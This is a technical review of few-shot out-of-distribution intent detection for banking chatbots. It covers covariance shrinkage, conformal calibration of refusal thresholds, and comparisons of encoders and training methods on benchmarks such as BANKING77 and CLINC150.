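$$\Sigma_{\text{shrink}} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{\Sigma} + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat{\Sigma})}{d}\, I$$

$d$ is the number of dimensions, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists. At $\alpha=1$ the score is ordinary Euclidean distance, up to a scale factor. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) describes the choice of $\alpha$ as a trade-off between bias and variance. The estimated matrix is right on average but very noisy, and mixing in the identity matrix reduces the noise but adds bias. The Ledoit-Wolf formula gives the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected squared error.

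Talur and colleagues used $\alpha=0.1$. In the seven-intent example, this value makes a deviation in one of the 740 unseen directions count about 250 times as much as one in a typical seen direction. New valid messages also deviate in the unseen directions, but the labelled examples, by construction, do not. The labelled examples' distances therefore can't be used to set the threshold.

Shrinkage nevertheless helped a lot where examples were scarcest. These are Talur and colleagues' 5-shot AUROCs:

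| Known intents | Examples for covariance | Plain Mahalanobis | With shrinkage | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 | 0.934 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 | 0.889 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 | 0.939 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.950 |

The advantage over the energy score, which needs no covariance matrix, is at most 1.5 points, while results on the three smaller tests varied by about 3 points or more between runs. None of the tests holds out fine-grained intents like those in banking, so the table doesn't show which score is best for near-OOD messages.

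With so few examples, the covariance estimate depends heavily on the developer's assumptions. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that the Bayesian prior strongly affects this estimate when a class has fewer examples than dimensions. In its experiments, a model that ignored correlations between dimensions detected near-OOD inputs better than one that used a single covariance matrix for all classes.

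With one example per class, even shrinkage fails because each example is its own class mean, so the within-class matrix and its trace are zero. Liu, Zhan and colleagues saw the Mahalanobis distance fail on LLaMA embeddings in this 1-shot setting. Cosine similarity avoids the problem because it doesn't estimate a spread, but it gives variation unrelated to the intent, such as politeness or length, as much weight as any other variation.

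### Thresholds

Suppose the detector scores 35 more ID messages, not used to build it, and rejects any message that scores below the second-lowest of these scores. The 35 scores divide the scale into 36 gaps, and a new ID message is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two gaps lie below the cut-off, so the detector rejects an average of 2/36 (5.6%) of ID messages and accepts 94.4%.

That figure is an average over all the sets of 35 messages the developers might have collected, but they have only one set. We can calculate how much the refusal rate varies between sets by replacing each score with its percentile among all possible ID messages. For randomly chosen messages, these percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, however good the detector is. The percentile of the second-lowest score is the share of ID messages that the detector will refuse. With 35 messages, this share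 follows a Beta(2, 34) distribution, which has a mean of 5.6% and a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points.

In general, if the cut-off is the $\ell$-th lowest of $n$ ID scores, the share of ID messages the detector refuses follows a Beta($\ell$, $n+1-\ell$) distribution (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*). The detector refuses more than 10% of ID messages only if at most one of the 35 scores falls in the lowest 10% of all ID scores, which happens 12% of the time.

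| Calibration scores | Cut-off | Average share of ID refused | Standard deviation | Chance of refusing over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2nd lowest | 5.6% | 3.8 points | 12% |
| 100 | 5th lowest | 5.0% | 2.1 points | 2.4% |
| 250 | 12th lowest | 4.8% | 1.3 points | 0.1% |

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the predicted Beta distribution by splitting 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. The 53 rates of wrongful refusal closely followed that distribution.

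An unlucky cut-off does more damage when the OOD inputs are near. With 35 scores, nine calibration sets out of ten give a cut-off that refuses between about 1% and 13% of ID messages. Under the normal model from the previous section, with ID and OOD means one standard deviation apart, the detector accepts 91% of OOD messages if it refuses 1% of ID messages, and 55% if it refuses 13%. With means three standard deviations apart, it accepts 25% and 3%, respectively.

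The calibration messages also have to be new, because the examples used to compute the centres score too well, for the reason given above. If the assistant has 35 labelled messages and its developers set aside two per intent, they get 14 calibration scores and have to estimate each centre from the remaining three examples.

### Conformal calibration and SCOPE

Conformal calibration turns this reasoning into a procedure with a guarantee. SCOPE, which Li, Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, applies it to a frozen LLM as follows:

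1. Divide the ID messages into separate sets for development, calibration and testing, and collect some OOD messages for development.
2. At each layer of the LLM, train a linear classifier to tell ID from OOD development messages by the embedding of the last token. Keep the layer with the best AUROC on further OOD messages, and change nothing after that.
3. Score the $M$ calibration messages, all of them ID, and set the cut-off so that about 95% pass.
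4. Refuse any new message that scores worse than the cut-off.

SCOPE then tests the stream of traffic as a whole. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises by a fixed factor with every refusal and shrinks with every acceptance. If the score reaches 100, SCOPE certifies that the stream contains more refusals than ID traffic would produce. The test can show that many customers are asking for something unsupported, but it can't identify a particular stolen-card report.

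With a 5% target and only 35 calibration messages, SCOPE's bound on wrongful refusals, $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$, is 7.8%. Like the 5.6% above, this figure concerns only the mean of the Beta distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the tail determines how often an unlucky calibration set occurs.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a small correction that keeps the average share of ID messages refused at or below the target. With 35 scores, the correction moves the cut-off from the second-lowest score to the lowest, which refuses 2.8% of ID messages on average. It also accepts more OOD messages, about 47% instead of 34% in the normal model with means two standard deviations apart. With fewer than 19 scores, even the lowest score is too high a cut-off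 for a 5% target, so the corrected rule has to accept everything.

A developer might prefer a guarantee about the one calibration set they have. Bates and colleagues and Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues both construct guarantees that hold for, say, 90% of calibration sets. These guarantees require stronger evidence before the detector refuses an input, so it catches fewer OOD inputs. To be 90% sure of refusing no more than 5% of ID messages, a developer needs at least 45 calibration scores, and with only 45 the cut-off must be set at the lowest score.

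None of these guarantees covers OOD messages, so random scores would satisfy them all while refusing about 5% of both OOD and ID messages. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore measure OOD rejection, but their results for near-OOD messages conflict. They split BANKING77 into 38 known and 39 unknown intents. In one comparison, using Llama 2, SCOPE's linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.958, and the calibrated cut-off refused 94% of OOD messages and 1.4% of ID ones. In a later analysis of different scores on the same kind of split, the linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.45 and refused 4% of OOD messages, no better than random scores. The Mahalanobis distance refused 18%. The paper describes this split as difficult but doesn't explain the discrepancy. In the same analysis, the linear classifier refused 94% of OOD messages when the known intents were about travel and the unknown ones about banking.

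SCOPE is also not a few-shot method. It trains on 70% of the ID messages, calibrates on another 10%, and needs OOD examples to choose its layer and score. Even with this much data, its cut-off rejected 8.6% of ID messages in a test on CLINC150's banking intents, against a target of 5%. This is consistent with its guarantee, which holds only on average.

*Exchangeability*, the condition that future ID messages resemble the calibration messages, may also fail because real traffic can change over time, as Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their tests, an LLM reworded 500 BANKING77 messages without changing the intent. The linear classifier rejected 13% of these valid requests, a nearest-neighbour score rejected 73%, and the Mahalanobis distance rejected nearly all of them. The last two scores had responded to the change in wording. A developer who calibrates on examples written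 in-house runs a similar risk, because customers may word their requests differently.

Even with exchangeable messages, the 5% target is an average over intents. With 50 equally common intents, a system could refuse every message for two of them and still meet it. Calibrating each intent separately would prevent this, but with only five scores per intent, even the most lenient cut-off short of accepting everything refuses 17% of valid messages on average.

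### Over-rejection and over-acceptance

With few examples, a detector can fail in either of two opposite ways. *Over-rejection* happens when its boundary fits the examples so tightly that it rejects valid messages that differ a little from them. Suppose a detector has five examples of an intent whose embeddings vary equally in 20 independent directions, and it accepts everything inside the smallest ball around the estimated centre that contains all five. If the true centre were known and used instead, one in six new valid messages would fall outside the ball. Because the detector estimates the centre from the same five examples, more than half of them fall outside.

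In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2022) report a pilot study that found this failure in two kinds of method. Density-based methods fit a region, such as a ball, around each intent. The K+1 classifiers the paper discusses train on artificial OOD examples, which can be made by mixing embeddings from two different intents. If five examples cover only part of an intent, some mixtures can fall where its other valid messages lie, and the classifier learns to reject those messages.

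*Over-acceptance* is the typical failure of a classifier trained only to separate the known classes. Such training teaches it which side of a boundary each example belongs on but sets no outer limit on a class. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes this for support vector machines, whose confidence rises with distance from the boundary. The same is true of a two-class softmax classifier with a linear boundary. If it is 88% confident at some distance, it is 98% confident at twice that distance and 99.8% at three times. A stolen-card report that emphasises a missing card more than any "link my card" example does could therefore get a higher confidence than those examples.

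Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of neural network almost always becomes highly confident far from its training data. Such a network is piecewise linear, so once an input is far enough out in almost any direction, the gaps between the logits keep growing with distance. This result concerns far inputs, whereas a near-OOD message may already lie among the messages of a known intent and so can receive high confidence without such extrapolation.

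Adding intents increases the risk of over-acceptance because an unknown message could be close to more centres. In Talur and colleagues' 10-shot experiments on CLINC150, the distance from an OOD message to the closest known centre fell by 20% when the number of known intents rose from 3 to 20. Detection became harder for both plain Mahalanobis distance and the shrinkage version, but the plain version caught up with the other because more intents also supply more examples for the covariance estimate.

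Which failure occurs depends on the cut-off as well as the type of method. Zhan and colleagues tested several detectors on CLINC150 with a quarter of the intents known and five examples for each. The OOD F1 can be calculated from the average F1 scores they report with and without the OOD class. It was close to zero for a detector that flags unusually isolated embeddings, so this distance-based method accepted nearly every unknown request. Maximum softmax probability with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 had an OOD F1 of almost 0.9, but its average F1 on the known intents was only 0.39. This suggests over-rejection, probably because a classifier with so little training rarely gives any one of 38 intents more than half of the probability.

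## Controlled tests: pre-trained encoders on near and far inputs

A controlled test keeps the classifier the same and changes only the kind of unknown message. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 with five encoders. The encoders were released between 2018 and 2020 and are now old, but the study covers classification with few labelled examples, fine-grained banking intents, and both near and far unknown messages.

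### Two datasets and five encoders

The tests used two datasets. BANKING77-OOS has 50 known and 27 held-out intents. The smaller dataset, CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS, covers two of CLINC150's domains, banking and credit cards. Each domain has ten known intents and five held-out intents that resemble some of the known ones. In banking, for example, "freeze_account" is held out, while "account_blocked" and "report_fraud" are known. Each domain has 500 ID test messages and 350 near-OOD ones. Both datasets use CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope test messages as far-OOD inputs.

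The encoders are BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and ToD-BERT, a version of BERT further pre-trained on conversations between customers and assistants. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each encoder on five or ten examples per known intent and scored inputs by maximum softmax probability.

They tuned the threshold separately for near and far unknowns. For near unknowns, they tuned it on messages from the same held-out intents as the test messages, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

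### Results with five and ten examples

RoBERTa did best overall. These are its results on BANKING77-OOS:

| Shots | Unknown messages | In-scope accuracy | OOD recall | OOD precision | Valid messages refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | near | 43.0% | 83.1% | 46.3% | 52% |
| 5 | far | 62.1% | 93.9% | 68.7% | 21% |
| 10 | near | 59.7% | 79.1% | 55.8% | 34% |
| 10 | far | 70.3% | 94.0% | 73.3% | 17% |

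The last column can be calculated from the others. In the first row, the system refused about 897 of the 1,080 near-OOD messages. A precision of 46.3% implies about 1,938 refusals in total, so the system also refused about 1,041 of the 2,000 valid messages.

The system therefore reaches 83.1% recall while refusing more than half of legitimate customer queries. Its precision of 46.3% is a modest improvement over refusing everything, which would give 35% precision and 100% recall on this test set. If only 5% of real traffic were OOD, about 8% of the system's refusals would be correct.

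Recall alone can rank the encoders in the wrong order. At 5 shots, BERT caught 90.9% of near-OOD messages, more than RoBERTa, but its in-scope accuracy was only 25.4%. The sum of in-scope accuracy and OOD recall, which Zhang and colleagues maximised when tuning the threshold, is more informative because a system that rejects every message as OOD scores exactly 100. On near-OOD messages, ALBERT reached 109.8, BERT 116.3 and RoBERTa 126.1. RoBERTa reached 156.0 on far-OOD messages.

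Part of the difference between near and far in the table comes from the thresholds. Catching near-OOD messages requires a stricter threshold, which makes the system refuse more valid messages. The comparison is cleaner in the banking domain of CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS. In both tests there, 5-shot RoBERTa has an in-scope accuracy of 83.8%, and the reported precision implies that it refuses 15% of valid messages, so the threshold was evidently the same. It missed 3.0% of far-OOD messages and 21.6% of near-OOD ones, about seven times the rate.

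These figures are also far better than those on BANKING77-OOS, even though the held-out intents in BANKING77-OOS were drawn at random rather than chosen to be confusing. The number and granularity of the known intents probably matter more here. With five examples for each of 50 overlapping intents, the classifier often assigns low confidence to valid messages, and a threshold can't separate these from unknown requests that also get low confidence.

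Doubling the number of examples raised RoBERTa's near-OOD sum from 126.1 to 138.8 on BANKING77-OOS, but only from 162.2 to 163.0 in the small banking domain. Pre-training on customer conversations did not help much. ToD-BERT, which was pre-trained this way, had a near-OOD sum of 118.2 on BANKING77-OOS at 5 shots, slightly above BERT's and well below RoBERTa's.

### Shared words explain only part of the confusion

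Zhang and colleagues examined the confidence scores behind these errors. In the banking domain, the scores of near-OOD messages were close to or overlapped with those of valid messages, while far-OOD messages scored lower. Training RoBERTa on the full training set instead of five examples per intent raised its confidence on near-OOD messages. With more labelled data, the classifier learns to separate the known intents more sharply, which also makes it somewhat more confident on messages that belong to none of them.

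The classifier also tends to confuse a given unknown intent with one or two particular known intents. For example, it confuses "bill_due" (when must I pay?) with "bill_balance" (how much do I owe?). Shared vocabulary may be the cause. After removing common function words, Zhang and colleagues counted the words that the two intents share, and "bill" was by far the most frequent, followed by "pay", "need", "know" and "due".

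They then replaced the five most frequent shared words in the development messages with blanks and ran the fully trained RoBERTa again. Most of the confusions remained. One "bill_due" message became "i ___ to ___ what day i ___ to ___ my water ___", and the model still assigned it to "bill_balance" with a confidence of 0.84. Little remained of a request to improve a credit score beyond a wish to make something "better", and the model assigned it to "credit_limit_change" with a confidence of 0.86.

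Removing a handful of telltale words from near-OOD messages did not lower the classifier's confidence. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the classifier accepts these messages only because they contain those words. A keyword filter is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of vocabulary. "Water" still hints at a household bill. The blanks are also a problem, because the fine-tuning data contained no messages full of them. High confidence on such odd inputs may be partly due to the general overconfidence of softmax classifiers. Zhang and colleagues masked at most five words because masking more would have left too little of the messages.

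The water-bill message does fit the earlier account of discarded features. The masking left the words "what day", which are the best remaining clue that the customer wants a due date. None of the ten known banking intents is specifically about a date, so representing that clue would have been little help in training.

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on news headlines, then made nonsense headlines by shuffling together words from the known categories. The best of eight detectors separated these from real headlines with an AUROC of only 0.676. So the right vocabulary is enough to make an input look familiar, although Zhang and colleagues' masked messages could look familiar without the most obvious shared words.

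### Frozen encoders and changes of domain

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) seem at first to contradict all this. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, they report that RoBERTa is a near-perfect detector without any fine-tuning. They apply the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores to its frozen embeddings.

They used posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, as ID data and seven other datasets as OOD data. Frozen RoBERTa had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of them and about 0.99 on the seventh, IMDB film reviews. Fine-tuning made detection worse. On one OOD set of sentence pairs, for example, the best fine-tuned nearest-neighbour detector accepted 39% of the texts at the 95% threshold, while the frozen one accepted none.

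These are all changes of domain, and often of length and format too. In Baran and colleagues' figures, subsets of 20 Newsgroups average more than 200 words per post, compared with about ten for the film-review sentences in SST-2, one of Uppaal and colleagues' OOD sets. A detector can separate such texts with little information about their meaning.

Uppaal and colleagues also ran one test within a single domain, with some categories of news headlines as ID and others as OOD. The ranking reversed:

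| RoBERTa on held-out news categories | AUROC | FAR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, nearest neighbours | 0.816 | 84.5% |
| Frozen, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 93.9% |
| Fine-tuned, nearest neighbours | 0.925 | 46.5% |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 0.877 | 46.7% |

Random scores would have a FAR@95 of 95%, so the frozen Mahalanobis detector was nearly useless here.

Their measurements of the embeddings explain both results. The frozen model places all texts from one domain in a single tight cluster, with the centres of two news categories only about 3 degrees apart on average. Headlines from unknown categories fall into the same cluster as the known ones, while a text from another domain lands in a different cluster and is easy to detect. Fine-tuning spreads the category centres to about 89 degrees apart. New categories can then stand out in the space between the known ones, but texts from other domains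 also move towards the known classes, because the model now places every text by the features that separate those classes.

The two studies agree when near-OOD and far-OOD inputs are considered separately. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned encoders detect near-OOD messages poorly, and Uppaal and colleagues found that frozen ones do even worse. Sali and Toraman interpret the two papers the same way and add their own banking example. A frozen DistilRoBERTa encoder with a trained classification layer and a fixed threshold of 0.9 caught only 42.5% of messages from held-out BANKING77 intents, even with about 130 training examples per known intent.

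The frozen model is not enough on its own either. When Uppaal and colleagues trained only a classification layer on top of it, accuracy on 20 Newsgroups reached 61% after 100 passes through the data, compared with 86% after ten passes with full fine-tuning. A developer could use a frozen model to catch far-OOD messages and a fine-tuned one for the rest. Uppaal and colleagues instead suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise, because far-OOD detection gets worse as fine-tuning continues. In one of their fine-tuning set-ups, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten.

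"Near perfect" does not extend to every far-OOD message that an assistant receives, either. Customers' requests are all short and conversational, whatever their topic. In May 2026, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested frozen models on CLINC150's own out-of-scope messages, the ones that Zhang and colleagues use as far-OOD. They fitted a single Gaussian to the embeddings of the known messages, ignoring the intent labels:

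| Frozen model | CLINC150, own OOD messages | Film reviews against other text collections |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.903 | 0.951 |

All values are AUROCs. Qwen3 is a family of LLMs from 2025. The newer and larger models improve detection when unknown messages resemble known ones, but not where BERT already did well. Barkley and colleagues conclude that strong frozen models reduce the need for fine-tuning. For text, though, 0.903 is below the almost 0.98 that Ren and colleagues reported for BERT fine-tuned with labels on the same dataset. CLINC150's known intents also cover ten domains, so the test doesn't show how well a frozen LLM would detect an unknown banking request among known banking requests.

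### Grading the distance

Baran and colleagues sort OOD inputs into several degrees of distance instead of two. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 66,000 headlines in seven news categories and tested it on ten held-out categories, tweets, reviews, and text in languages other than English. Three of their eight detectors show the pattern (all values are AUROCs):

| OOD inputs | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Nearest neighbours |
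|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out news categories | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.801 |
| Tweets on similar topics | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.929 |
| Film and customer reviews (three datasets) | 0.842–0.966 | 0.926–0.996 | 0.964–0.998 |
| Other languages | 0.951 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

Detection mostly improves with distance, and held-out categories from the same source are hardest for all three. These stay hard even with thousands of training examples, so having few examples can't be the whole reason near-OOD detection fails.

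The row for tweets is harder to interpret. Baran and colleagues count tweets as near-OOD but note that their topics resemble the news categories. A tweet about a known topic is arguably a familiar class in a new style, so a detector that rejects it is responding to covariate shift. The nearest-neighbour detector may score high on tweets because of their style, which has little effect on the softmax probability.

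The choice of held-out classes also matters. Uppaal and colleagues likewise fine-tuned RoBERTa on news headlines from the same source and used nearest neighbours, but their AUROC on held-out categories was 0.925, compared with 0.801 in the other study. The two studies divided the categories differently, and their training details differed. The 12-point gap is larger than most of the differences between detectors in the table.

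A more recent test uses a similar scale for intents. Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, present a software library that trains text classifiers automatically and adds an OOD detector. They define four distances:

1. *Close*: held-out intents from the same broad category as known ones.
2. *Mid*: held-out intents from other categories of the same dataset.
3. *Far*: messages from a different dataset.
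4. *Very far*: gibberish made of random letters.

Their experiments, published in March 2026, cover the last three in equal shares. The mid-distance messages come from a random fifth of the eligible intents in each dataset. Every intent in BANKING77 is about banking, so its mid-distance messages are near-OOD by the definition used here, much like those from Zhang and colleagues' held-out intents. The tests use full training sets, with at least 100 examples for each intent.

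Arshinov and colleagues publish one OOD F1 for the whole mixture, with no breakdown by distance. A bank would most want to know how well a detector catches unknown banking requests, and the combined score doesn't show this. A detector that caught all the gibberish and all the messages from other datasets, but no unknown banking requests, would still have an OOD recall of 67%. Baran and colleagues' older figures therefore remain the better evidence on how detection changes with distance.

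The pooled scores are also hard to compare between datasets. Without OOD examples in training, the library's OOD F1 was 0.433 on BANKING77 and 0.761 on SNIPS, which has only seven intents. Each dataset has about as many OOD test messages as one of its larger known intents has messages. If that refers to the intent's test messages, OOD messages make up roughly a sixth of a test with five known intents and 2% of a test with 50. A detector with 80% recall that wrongly refuses 5% of valid messages would have an F1 of 0.78 on the first test and 0.37 on the second. The low score on BANKING77 may therefore be a poor measure of how hard banking messages are.

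### Adding OOD examples to the training data

Arshinov and colleagues also trained the library's classifiers with OOD examples as an extra class. The amount was half the size of the ID training set, again divided equally between held-out intents, other datasets and gibberish. They compared this K+1 classifier with the library's standard detector, which uses a Mahalanobis distance and tunes its threshold on gibberish. The OOD F1 scores were:

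| Dataset | No OOD examples in training | OOD examples in training |
|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 0.433 | 0.362 |
| HWU64 | 0.378 | 0.276 |
| MASSIVE | 0.515 | 0.471 |
| SNIPS | 0.761 | 0.782 |

HWU64 and MASSIVE are collections of requests to general-purpose assistants. Supplying OOD examples lowered the score on three of the four datasets, while the F1 on known intents changed by less than one point on all four. AutoIntent, a competing library that needs OOD examples before it can reject anything, did even worse, with an OOD F1 of at most 0.179 on BANKING77.

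A lower F1 is weak evidence that OOD training examples do harm, because when only 2% of test messages are OOD, a small increase in refusals of valid messages lowers F1 substantially. For a detector with 80% recall, refusing 4% of valid messages instead of 3% lowers OOD F1 from 0.48 to 0.42. The extra class could easily cause such an increase, because one in three training messages was OOD, a far higher share than in the test, which biased the classifier towards refusing messages. Larson and colleagues found that more OOD training examples improved recall, which doesn't penalise additional refusals of valid messages.

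The kind of OOD examples used in training probably matters more than their number. Two thirds of the OOD examples in Arshinov and colleagues' training data were gibberish or came from another dataset, and such examples do little to help a classifier learn the boundaries of known banking intents.

In *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification* (2024), Li, Larson and Leach used ChatGPT to create five datasets of messages that share features with the known intents but belong to none of them. All three types of classifier they tested detected these messages less reliably than ordinary out-of-scope ones. Adding some of the generated messages to the training data improved detection of both kinds.

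This is an easy way to get the near-OOD training data that a K+1 classifier needs. Some of the improvement on the generated messages may come from learning to recognise ChatGPT's style, since the same method produced the training and test messages. The improvement on ordinary out-of-scope messages is harder to explain that way. A developer still has to check the generated messages, because a request written to be almost in scope may actually be in scope, and training on it would teach the assistant to refuse valid requests.

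## Controlled tests: training encoders with few examples per class

A developer can change how the encoder learns from the few examples of known classes instead of collecting OOD examples. Better training can stop the system from refusing or misrouting valid messages and help it catch more unknown requests. Papers often combine both effects in one score, although one can improve without the other.

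### High accuracy from refusing almost everything

Zhan and colleagues' pilot study, which found over-rejection, shows that a combined score can be misleading. They trained two leading methods on five examples for each known intent in CLINC150. *Adaptive decision boundaries* (ADB), from 2021, learns a centre and a boundary around it for each known intent. It rejects messages outside every boundary and assigns the rest to the nearest centre. *DCL*, also from 2021, is a K+1 classifier whose OOD training examples are texts from other datasets and mixtures of embeddings from different known intents.

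The test set has 5,700 messages. When a quarter of the intents are known, only 1,140 messages belong to those intents and the other 80% count as OOD, so a system that labels every message OOD is 80% accurate.

| Intents known | System | Accuracy | F1 on known intents | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | Refuse everything | 80.0% | 0 | 0.889 |
| A quarter | ADB | 77.9% | 0.522 | 0.863 |
| A quarter | DCL | 86.5% | 0.476 | 0.922 |
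| Three quarters | Refuse everything | 41% | 0 | 0.58 |
| Three quarters | ADB | 70.4% | 0.671 | 0.731 |
| Three quarters | DCL | 65.5% | 0.541 | 0.702 |

With a quarter of the intents known, ADB scores lower on both accuracy and OOD F1 than a system that refuses every message. DCL scores well on both, but its low F1 on known intents suggests that it refuses many valid messages. Its accuracy and OOD F1 are consistent with catching 99% of unknown messages and refusing about 63% of valid ones, though other combinations would also fit. With three quarters of the intents known, refusing a message is correct less often, and DCL does worse than ADB.

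Zhan and colleagues therefore rely on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all K+1 classes with equal weight. This has the opposite drawback of giving the OOD class little weight, only 1/39 of the average with 38 known intents, although OOD messages misclassified as known intents also lower those intents' precision.

### Synthetic embeddings

Their remedy creates more training data from the same few examples:

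1. BERT turns each labelled message into an embedding.
2. Random *dropout* sets about 30% of the values in an embedding to zero, and a small network learns to restore the original. Such a network is a *denoising autoencoder*.
3. Damaging and restoring the labelled embeddings again produces new ones that are similar to the originals but not identical. Each keeps the intent of its original. With 15 synthetic embeddings per real one, five examples become 80.
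4. Mixtures of embeddings from two different intents stand in for OOD messages: $z_{\text{OOD}} = \alpha z_i + (1-\alpha) z_j$, with $\alpha$ drawn at random between 0 and 1.
5. A K+1 classifier trains on the real, synthetic and mixed embeddings. It needs no threshold.

The last two steps largely follow DCL, but the mixtures now come from a wider range of known examples, and the method uses no outside text.

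Zhan and colleagues tested it on BANKING77 with 5% of the training data, about six examples per intent. These are the macro-F1 scores, including the OOD class:

| Method | A quarter known | Half known | Three quarters known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCL | 0.339 | 0.391 | 0.456 |
| ADB | 0.377 | 0.459 | 0.553 |
| SEG | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.588 |
| Synthetic embeddings | 0.482 | 0.589 | 0.631 |

SEG, which models each intent as a Gaussian cluster, is a stronger competitor than ADB here. The lead over SEG shrinks from 9 points to 4 as more intents become known.

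This test measures near-OOD detection because the unknown messages are also banking requests. With half of the intents known, the published averages imply an OOD F1 of about 0.73 for DCL and 0.75 for the new method, while F1 on the known intents rises from 0.38 to 0.59. With three quarters known, OOD F1 rises from 0.48 to 0.53 and known-intent F1 from 0.46 to 0.63. The method therefore improves on DCL mainly in classifying messages with known intents. The improvement over ADB in OOD F1 is larger with half known, but ADB's 0.60 there is below the 0.67 that a system would get by rejecting every message.

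The figures for the test with a quarter of the intents known are odd. They imply an OOD F1 of 0.37 for the new method, compared with 0.87 for ADB. A system with an OOD F1 of 0.37 would accept at least 70% of unknown messages in this test, and could hardly reach the reported 0.49 on known intents. One of the published averages may be a misprint. Either way, the 0.482 in the table is poor evidence of better near-OOD detection.

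Synthetic embeddings can help OOD detection more when the original method accepts too many unknown messages. On CLINC150 with a quarter of the intents known, SEG alone had an implied OOD F1 of about 0.06, so it accepted almost every unknown message. Adding synthetic embeddings to its training data raised OOD F1 to 0.87 and F1 on known intents from 0.37 to 0.64. Refusing every message would give a slightly higher OOD F1, but SEG with synthetic embeddings also accepts and correctly classifies many messages with known intents.

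It's less clear why the synthetic embeddings work. Zhan and colleagues varied the share of values that dropout removes when generating them. With half or three quarters of the intents known, the classifier's performance stayed fairly steady, even at dropout rates that leave little of the original message. They argue that bad synthetic embeddings do little harm because mixtures made from them still resemble OOD inputs. Some of the gain may instead come from giving known intents more weight during training, in which case it would matter less whether the new examples are realistic.

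*DROID* (2025), a later method, combines a general encoder with one adapted to the domain. It trains on both synthetic and open-domain outliers, but the open-domain ones are mostly far-OOD, so their use for near-OOD detection is doubtful.

### Borrowing from natural language inference

A denoising autoencoder can only use the information in the messages it gets. A developer can instead train the encoder first on a related task with plenty of data. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Several of these researchers later worked on BANKING77-OOS.

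Their method, DNNC, compares a new message $u$ with every labelled example $e$. An ordinary nearest-neighbour detector computes the two embeddings separately. DNNC puts both texts into RoBERTa together, so the model can relate individual words in one to words in the other, and turns the resulting embedding $h$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$S(u,e) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. A high score means the two texts have the same intent. The system outputs the intent of the best-matching example, or refuses if the best score is below a threshold.

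Training on pairs also gets more training examples from a small dataset. With 15 intents and five messages each, the 75 messages form 300 ordered pairs with the same intent and 5,250 with different intents. Some different-intent pairs are close in meaning, such as a "bill_due" message paired with a "bill_balance" message. SetFit, a method that developers have tried in deployed assistants, also learns from pairs.

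These are results for the banking domain of CLINC150, with 15 known intents and the dataset's own OOD messages. The last column follows from the reported precision:

| Method | In-scope accuracy | OOD recall | Valid messages refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, 5-shot | 79.7% | 93.3% | 17% |
| Separate embeddings, 5-shot | 78.4% | 92.0% | 19% |
| DNNC without NLI, 5-shot | 83.4% | 93.2% | 8% |
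| DNNC, 5-shot | 88.6% | 94.7% | 7% |
| Softmax classifier, 50-shot | 90.0% | 93.3% | 8% |

With five examples per intent, DNNC nearly matches a classifier that has 50. The encoder that produced the separate embeddings was also trained on NLI data, so NLI alone doesn't explain the result. Reading the two messages together clearly helps. *The Devil is in the Details* (Mesgar, Tran and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that models that read both messages together did best at few-shot intent classification, which involves only known intents.

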